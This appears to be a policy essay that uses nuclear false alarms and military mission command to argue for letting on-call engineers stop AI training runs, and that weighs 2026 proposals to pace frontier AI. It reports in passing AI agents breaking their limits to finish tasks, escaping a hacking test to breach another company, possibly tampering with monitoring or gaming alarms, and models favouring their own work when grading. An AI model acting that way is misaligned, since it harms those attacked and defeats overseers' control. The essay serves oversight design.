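On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Data simulating an attack had got into the live system.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains how officers at other command centres could check the warning. They had two sets of displays, one with NORAD's analysis and one with data straight from some of the sensors. If either suggested a threat, the four centres held a conference call. In June the analysis showed missiles and the sensor data did not, so the officers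 had good evidence that the fault lay somewhere between the sensors and the analysis display.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Imbrie and Buchanan's book about AI and war, recounts how the warning system reported one American missile, then two more, then another two. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, waited before reporting a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles.

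By Korobushin's figures, an officer had about 16 minutes to question the first signal. Soviet satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and the military waited for radar to confirm it about 14 minutes before impact. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, sending the order took 13 seconds and preparing the missiles took 60 seconds, less than three minutes remained. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so we cannot know how close his superiors would have come to war if he had reported the signal as a real attack.

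In 1980 and 1983, people could check the alarm against evidence from outside the system that raised it, and they held back because they doubted it. The on-call staff at OpenAI in June 2026 also doubted whether an alarm was serious, but they responded by letting the run continue. Human judgement is safer when the easiest choice for someone who is unsure is also the one that can be undone.

Feaver therefore favours reforms that give leaders more time to decide, as long as the weapons remain usable. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, argues for giving the president the option of a delayed response, so that he need not decide during an attack.

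### Mission command

Eisenhower's instructions suited a few situations that planners could describe beforehand. Armies also need subordinates who can respond to unforeseen situations. In mission command, a superior states an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates choose how to achieve that purpose.

The idea comes from Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, reformers wanted officers who could act without waiting for detailed orders. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, relied on such officers because his armies were too large and too spread out for one man to direct.

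The US Army's 2019 doctrine lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result. A mission order tells subordinates what to accomplish and leaves the method to them. If the order no longer fits the situation, they are supposed to act on the intent without waiting for a new order. The commander accepts that some of the subordinates' reasonable decisions will turn out badly.

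Delegating authority requires long preparation. Officers who have trained together can predict what a colleague will do with a two-line order, while strangers may read the same order in opposite ways.

The battle of Spicheren in August 1870 is evidence both for and against the practice. A Prussian general, acting on his own initiative, attacked French troops on a strong hillside because he wrongly believed they were retreating. Neighbouring commanders heard the guns and marched to help him without orders, and the French withdrew. The Prussians won, but they lost more men than the French and upset Moltke's larger plan.

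Historians often credit mission command for German successes in later wars, but the German army also had well-trained officers and sometimes faced slow opponents, so it is hard to tell how much mission command contributed. Modern armies praise mission command but find it harder to practise. Feaver and Geers quote a retired American general, Dave Deptula, who, when asked about micromanagement, urged commanders to delegate authority over attacks to the lowest possible level. They note that President Barack Obama watched the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden live and could have given orders during it. They expect future leaders to involve themselves more because the technology lets them.

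An AI agent that receives a goal and chooses its own methods is much like a subordinate under mission command. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke the limits they had been given in order to complete their task. Mission command assumes a shared understanding of which limits matter and why, and nobody can yet confirm that an AI agent has it. So the staff who supervise the agents are better candidates for delegated authority.

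### Why stopping is safer to delegate

The nuclear cases involve delegating the power to proceed. If a commander launches a missile by mistake, no superior can correct it. Bombers were less dangerous because they could turn back, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

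An engineer who mistakenly pauses a training run loses some hours of work, and a manager can restart the run the next day. If the engineer mistakenly lets the run continue, the agents may break into another company or steal credentials, and stopping the run later will not undo that.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm from continuing if it is, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary stop. If a stop would prevent all of the harm, the engineer should order it when

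*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which means when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If an unnecessary stop costs $1 million and the possible harm is $99 million, a 1% chance of real danger is enough. For a nuclear launch, the mistaken action is the catastrophic one, so the required certainty is close to 100%. An on-call engineer can reasonably act alone on a suspicion, but a general cannot.

Because some stops are hard to reverse, a stop order needs to be in writing and to list what it does not cover, such as the systems that monitor other agents. During the Battle of the Marne in September 1914, the German high command sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, to visit its armies with only spoken instructions. He believed the instructions allowed him to order a retreat, and he did so. The retreat ended Germany's hope of a quick victory, and officers argued for years about whether he had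 exceeded his authority.

Some decisions to proceed are easy to reverse, such as restarting a small run without network access. Wider agreement matters most for decisions a company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The same applies to restarting a large run after a security breach, because the harm may happen before anyone can stop the run again.

Feaver and Geers made a similar distinction for computer attacks. They expected some automation of the response because defenders may have only moments to act. They considered defensive measures such as blocking malicious traffic easy to delegate, because a defender can block an attack without knowing who launched it. But a counterattack against the wrong country could start a conflict. In 2018 the US government nevertheless delegated more authority over offensive cyber operations to the defence secretary.

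Most writing that connects nuclear command with AI is about a different question, which is whether AI should have any part in warning or launch systems. Imbrie and Buchanan discuss this using the examples of Petrov and the Dead Hand. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the closest any AI company has publicly come to using predelegation for its own research. OpenAI has not published the full terms of that authority, so the following order illustrates what such terms could be.

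### A sample stop order

1. *Holders.* The engineer on call and the deputy on call may each order a stop alone. They may not pass this authority to anyone else or to an AI system.
2. *Trigger.* Either may act on a credible sign that an agent has reached a network outside its test, gained control of a system meant to contain it, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, or interfered with its monitoring. They do not have to confirm the sign first. It makes no difference that the test was designed to elicit hacking.
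3. *Action.* They suspend the run, save its state, disconnect it from all networks and preserve the records.
4. *Limits.* They may not delete anything, switch off monitoring, or interrupt a service that customers use. They may not restart the run.
5. *Notice.* Within one hour they tell the head of safety, the head of research and the chair of the board's safety committee what they saw.
6. *Review.* Within 24 hours, three people decide whether to resume: a security specialist, a researcher who studies model behaviour, and a manager with no stake in the run. All three must agree and give written reasons.
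7. *Duration.* The run stays suspended until they agree. If they have not agreed within 24 hours, the board's safety committee takes over and has 72 hours to decide. If it misses that deadline, the run stays suspended.
8. *Protection.* Nobody may punish an employee for a stop ordered in good faith, even if it was a mistake.
9. *Expiry.* The order lapses after six months unless the board's safety committee reviews and renews it.

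Under this order, OpenAI's responders could not have dismissed the alert of 27 June 2026 as normal for a hacking test. The order has an expiry date because of the orders that Johnson corrected in 1968. But if the committee lets the order expire, the engineers lose their authority to stop a run, so the company should also have to suspend its high-risk tests until the committee renews it.

### False alarms, deliberate triggering and fear

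Suppose the order causes one false alarm a week on a continuous run. If each review takes the full 24 hours, the company loses 14% of its running time, and managers will soon press for a narrower trigger. If the reviewers usually finish in two hours, the loss falls to about 1%. The company can tolerate a sensitive trigger if it keeps reviewers available at night and at weekends. It should also give engineers a second source of evidence to compare with the alarm, as officers did in 1980, such as network records that the agents cannot alter.

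Somebody might also trigger a stop on purpose. An employee might want to delay a rival team, an outside attacker might imitate the signs of an escape, or an agent might learn that setting off the alarm ends a test it is about to fail. The order limits what any of them could gain, because the run's state is saved and monitoring continues. Repeated stops could still do damage, so the reviewers should be able to rule that a particular sign no longer justifies a stop on that run. They should have to record the ruling and give it an end date, or the exception could become a way around the whole order.

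The hardest problem is that people may be afraid they will be punished for stopping a run. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. An engineer who halts an expensive run the week before a release may expect something similar, and the protection clause will not help much if a manager stops giving them good assignments. Letting either of two people order a stop alone helps a little, because the decision doesn't depend on the more timid one.

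Practice probably helps more. Armies have officers practice taking initiative before they have to do it in battle, and a company could similarly hold unannounced drills in which engineers stop real runs. The board's committee could also review cases in which the trigger was met and nobody acted. If it reviews only the stops, engineers will learn that they have to justify halting a run but not letting one continue.

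## Proposals to slow AI development or speed up decisions

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 address the pace of AI research as a whole. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recounts that in July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Some researchers think pacing is too little and want a halt, while others would focus on helping institutions decide faster.

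### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a proposed US law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or outside organisations they license would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report, adds that agencies could block a model that reached certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

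The newest part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

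Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and may lengthen it. Parekh notes that safety and security staff can still use the new model during those days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and rivals. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind, one of those rivals, had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

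Congress may take a long time to pass such a law, so what states can do in the meantime matters. Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). States could then go further in most areas.

### Stop first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the waiting period but considers it far too weak. Its *Reacting to Dario's We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American officials would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

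*AI 2040* describes the AI Futures Project's preferred scenario, in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The deal relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat against computing power that is modelled on nuclear deterrence.

A pause could begin with a simple rule requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers, leaving none for training. Later, the government might require them to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that passed off other work as safety research would give its results to competitors. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests making companies wait about nine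 months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also wants AI development to stop until alignment and security are much better, and that he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

These researchers disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries have to slow down together. Nobody has evidence that could settle how long alignment will take. American law could provide much of the time needed if it takes a year or two, but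 ten years would require an agreement with China.

Such an agreement would also need verification. Anthropic once suggested a "global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. The company acknowledged that the leading laboratories would have to show credibly that they had slowed down. This would be harder to verify than missile numbers, because a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that serves customers. The United States and China have taken one modest step, a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

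### Preparing institutions

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Chan et al. and the Institute for Progress want to make such institutions faster. Proposals for doing so include emergency plans, better reporting, crisis exercises, and AI tools for officials.

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has a similar strategy called Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 473* that the strategy calls for the government to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. The government would write "break-glass" plans for crises, train regulators, give decision-makers better information, and develop technology to verify agreements.

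Preparation is worth doing whether or not AI research accelerates. An emergency plan would have helped the Commerce Department in June 2026, when research was moving at most two or three times as fast as it used to. At ten times the old pace, institutions could keep up only by settling most questions beforehand and delegating the rest.

### How a wait slows research

There are two published estimates of how much Amodei's waiting period would delay AI, one by Lifland and one in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate models.

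During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new model that is waiting. They therefore finish the next model somewhat late. That model has to wait too, so the delays add up.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each new model takes six months of research at the old pace, and research now runs twice as fast. Each model makes research 50% faster once the company is allowed to use it. The table shows the month in which the company finishes each model.

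| Model | Without a wait | With a two-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Second | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Third | 6.3 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 7.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 7.8 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Research continues during each wait, so the fifth model is delayed by only a little more than a single wait. If research stopped during each wait, that model would be eight months late. The delay keeps growing with later models, so a 60-day wait can postpone a distant milestone by more than 60 days.

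The published estimates come from a much more detailed model, but they follow the same pattern.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days' wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
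| 14 days' wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days' wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days' wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He calls these assumptions generous. Congress is unlikely to act that quickly, and Amodei's wait covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could make a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the wait.

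The estimated effect of the six-week delay is much smaller because Anthropic is delaying one training run once, whereas a waiting period would apply repeatedly as research accelerated. Anthropic's researchers also continue smaller experiments until January, so they can start the large run with better methods. In the AI Futures model, this recovers about 95% of the six weeks. Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the time, according to Slashdot. He may be thinking of when the next model will be ready, whereas Lifland estimates when AI becomes dangerous. A delay to one model need not delay later progress by the same amount. Lifland suspects his model slightly underestimates the delay.

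A 60-day wait is too short by Amodei's standard, because the resulting delay of 126 days is about a third of the extra year he hoped for. At the same ratio, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls as the wait grows, from 2.6 days for the 14-day wait to 2.1 for the 60-day wait. The AI Futures Project's nine months looks better matched to the goal.

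These numbers also depend on how quickly AI learns the hardest parts of research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the AI Futures model to include tasks that are difficult to supervise, such as judging whether a good test score reflects real usefulness. In the altered model, AI outperforms top human experts in June 2027 if it improves at this judgement as fast as at its other research skills, and in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. This assumption moves the date by 20 months, almost five times the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait. Their estimate is therefore useful for comparing long and short waits, but unreliable for predicting when such AI will arrive.

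### What a board would do with 60 days

A waiting period can also give people time to act on what they learn about a model, and a modest delay may be enough for that. Anthropic used its pretraining delay to move staff to security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times. It could have fixed some of them without a delay, and it has not said how many were serious. But the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and the repairs may have been worth far more than that.

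annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait designed for this second purpose. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and the clock starts. For at least ten days, perhaps rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing. Training can continue meanwhile. In an emergency, such as an attack by another model that the new one could counter, the auditor may release a named version early for that purpose alone, and a higher authority later confirms or revokes the exception.

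The fingerprint prevents the developer from testing one version and deploying another. The wait blocks more than Amodei's, which covers only research that makes future models more capable. Neither proposal would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because both allow testing and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability.

Boards of large listed companies meet about every 45 days, so a 14-day wait includes a scheduled meeting less than a third of the time, while a 60-day wait always includes one. A company and its regulator might use the longer period as follows.

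| Days | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | Evaluators test the model, the company repairs faults, and they test it again, for three rounds of ten days |
| 31 to 40 | Evaluators write up their findings and the company replies |
| 41 to 50 | The board's safety committee questions both sides and votes on whether researchers may use the model, and with what access |
| 51 to 60 | The agency decides whether to extend the wait |

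In 14 days, the evaluators would complete only one round and have four days left for everything else. METR needed 113 days to publish its review of Anthropic's July models, although it could have given the board a shorter, private report sooner.

The directors also need to know beforehand which findings would make them refuse. Otherwise they may spend the 60 days discussing results they had no plan to act on. Amodei's outline makes this more likely, because the wait ends automatically unless an agency extends it. A stricter law could keep the model out of research until the board had voted and published its reasons.

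Faster research would make the timetable harder to keep. In the invented example, the company finishes its fourth model while the third is still awaiting review, and its fifth while the fourth is, so the committee has two models to review at once. The agency would face the same problem at every company it supervised.

### AI help for officials and directors

If AI speeds up research, it might also speed up oversight of that research. Models can already read thousands of pages of agents' records in an afternoon, compare a safety report with the promises in a company's policy, or sort a hundred incident notices by urgency. This mostly shortens the time needed to notice a problem and prepare a decision.

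Amdahl's law limits the gain here too. Suppose an agency takes 40 days to reach a decision, with 24 spent on reading and drafting and 16 on meetings, replies from the company and a vote. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times as fast, the decision still takes about 18 days. Some of the 16 days protect the company's right to answer, so an agency should be reluctant to cut them.

It is less clear that models can judge safety research well. Whether an experiment shows that a system is safe is the kind of question ronbodkin calls hard to supervise, so a model has few reliable answers to learn from. He only assumes that models will improve slowly on such questions, but there is good reason for caution. A summary that misses a weak experiment can read as smoothly as one that catches it, so a busy director may not notice the difference.

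The most serious problem is that officials may depend on the systems they are reviewing. METR, for example, had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack in which the same model had taken part. Models can also be biased without intent to deceive. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. They tested much older models, but the finding is a reason not to let a model grade its own safety case.

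An agency can reduce the danger by using an older model that has already completed its review, or one from another developer. Neither is fully independent, since developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text. Staff should also be able to click through from every claim in a summary to the original record, and check a random sample themselves. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. An agency could likewise plant known flaws in some of the documents it gives its AI tools and publish how many flaws the tools miss.

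### What crisis exercises have shown

Nuclear power stations provide the best evidence that practice can make decisions fast. In drills, the staff of an American plant have 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks how often they are both on time and correct over two years, and inspects a plant more closely if its rate falls below 90%. Nearly all plants stay above that. The decisions are quick partly because staff use tables, prepared in advance, that match instrument readings to classes of emergency. AI companies do not yet have such tables, although OpenAI's severity scale could become one.

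Unannounced exercises tend to give worse results. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ordered an immediate drill of the plan to fly the president out of Washington during a nuclear attack. Brzezinski wrote that the helicopter took about two and a half times as long to arrive as planned. Guards who were not expecting it nearly shot it down when it returned. OpenAI's 35-second halt deserves a similar test that starts with an unexpected alert instead of an instruction to stop.

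Exercises for senior officials have more often exposed gaps in knowledge and authority. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, former officials played members of the National Security Council during two simulated weeks of an epidemic, with only 12 million doses of vaccine for the country. The designers concluded that leaders were unfamiliar with the options and their consequences, so the players had to learn about smallpox while deciding who would get the vaccine. In 2019, participants in an influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and the government had little time to fix this before Covid-19 arrived.

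Tabletop exercises like these are poor at measuring how long a decision takes, because the organisers choose when the next event happens and everyone has cleared their diary. The exercises the AI Futures Project used in writing *AI 2040* share this weakness. An exercise that began with a telephone call on an ordinary Saturday would show more about how long decisions take. The organisers could record when the first engineer saw the alert, when a director heard of it, and when somebody stopped the run.

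### Objections to pacing

Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had quickly supported Amodei's September essay, but Parekh recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented and that Washington called it a hoax.

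One common objection is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Limiting the law to companies near the frontier would spare most start-ups the cost of audits and resident evaluators, though a start-up that caught up would face all these costs at once. The waiting period would do little to protect the leading company, because the company with the best new model loses the most by leaving it idle. The greater risk of capture is in licensing the outside testers, since few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for the companies.

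Some critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the company's earlier appeal was a genuine call to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic gives something up by running the 14-day trial, but Gould and Bostock estimate that the trial gains barely a month. Legislators would not have to judge Amodei's motives if they made the wait binding on every company.

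The risk of losing ground to China is a more substantial objection. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace, but they might slow down too. They learn partly by training on the answers of American models, and perhaps by stealing methods, and the AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would give them less to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the United States can restrain China in other ways, and supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. These replies are reasonable for a two-month wait but much less reassuring for a slowdown of many years, which is why Lifland would attempt one only with a Chinese agreement.

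A government could also use the power to slow companies down against a company it disliked, as critics suspected when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and left OpenAI's alone. The AI Futures Project considers limits on computing power harder to abuse than limits based on a judgement of risk, because they apply to all frontier companies equally. Lifland still agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The agency would need little discretion to enforce a fixed wait but a good deal to extend it, so any extension should apply to every model above a stated level of capability.

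Research may never accelerate as much as these proposals assume. Sceptics of recursive self-improvement include Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and Luuk's simulations give one reason for doubt, since experiments take time however clever the researcher is. The AI Futures Project replies that a waiting period has its largest effect when research accelerates quickly. If the sceptics are right, each new model speeds up research only slightly, and a company loses little by using the old one for another two months. This is a good argument for a waiting period as insurance, though the auditors and security would cost the same however fast research accelerated. The argument does not apply to a full pause, which would be very expensive if the acceleration never came.
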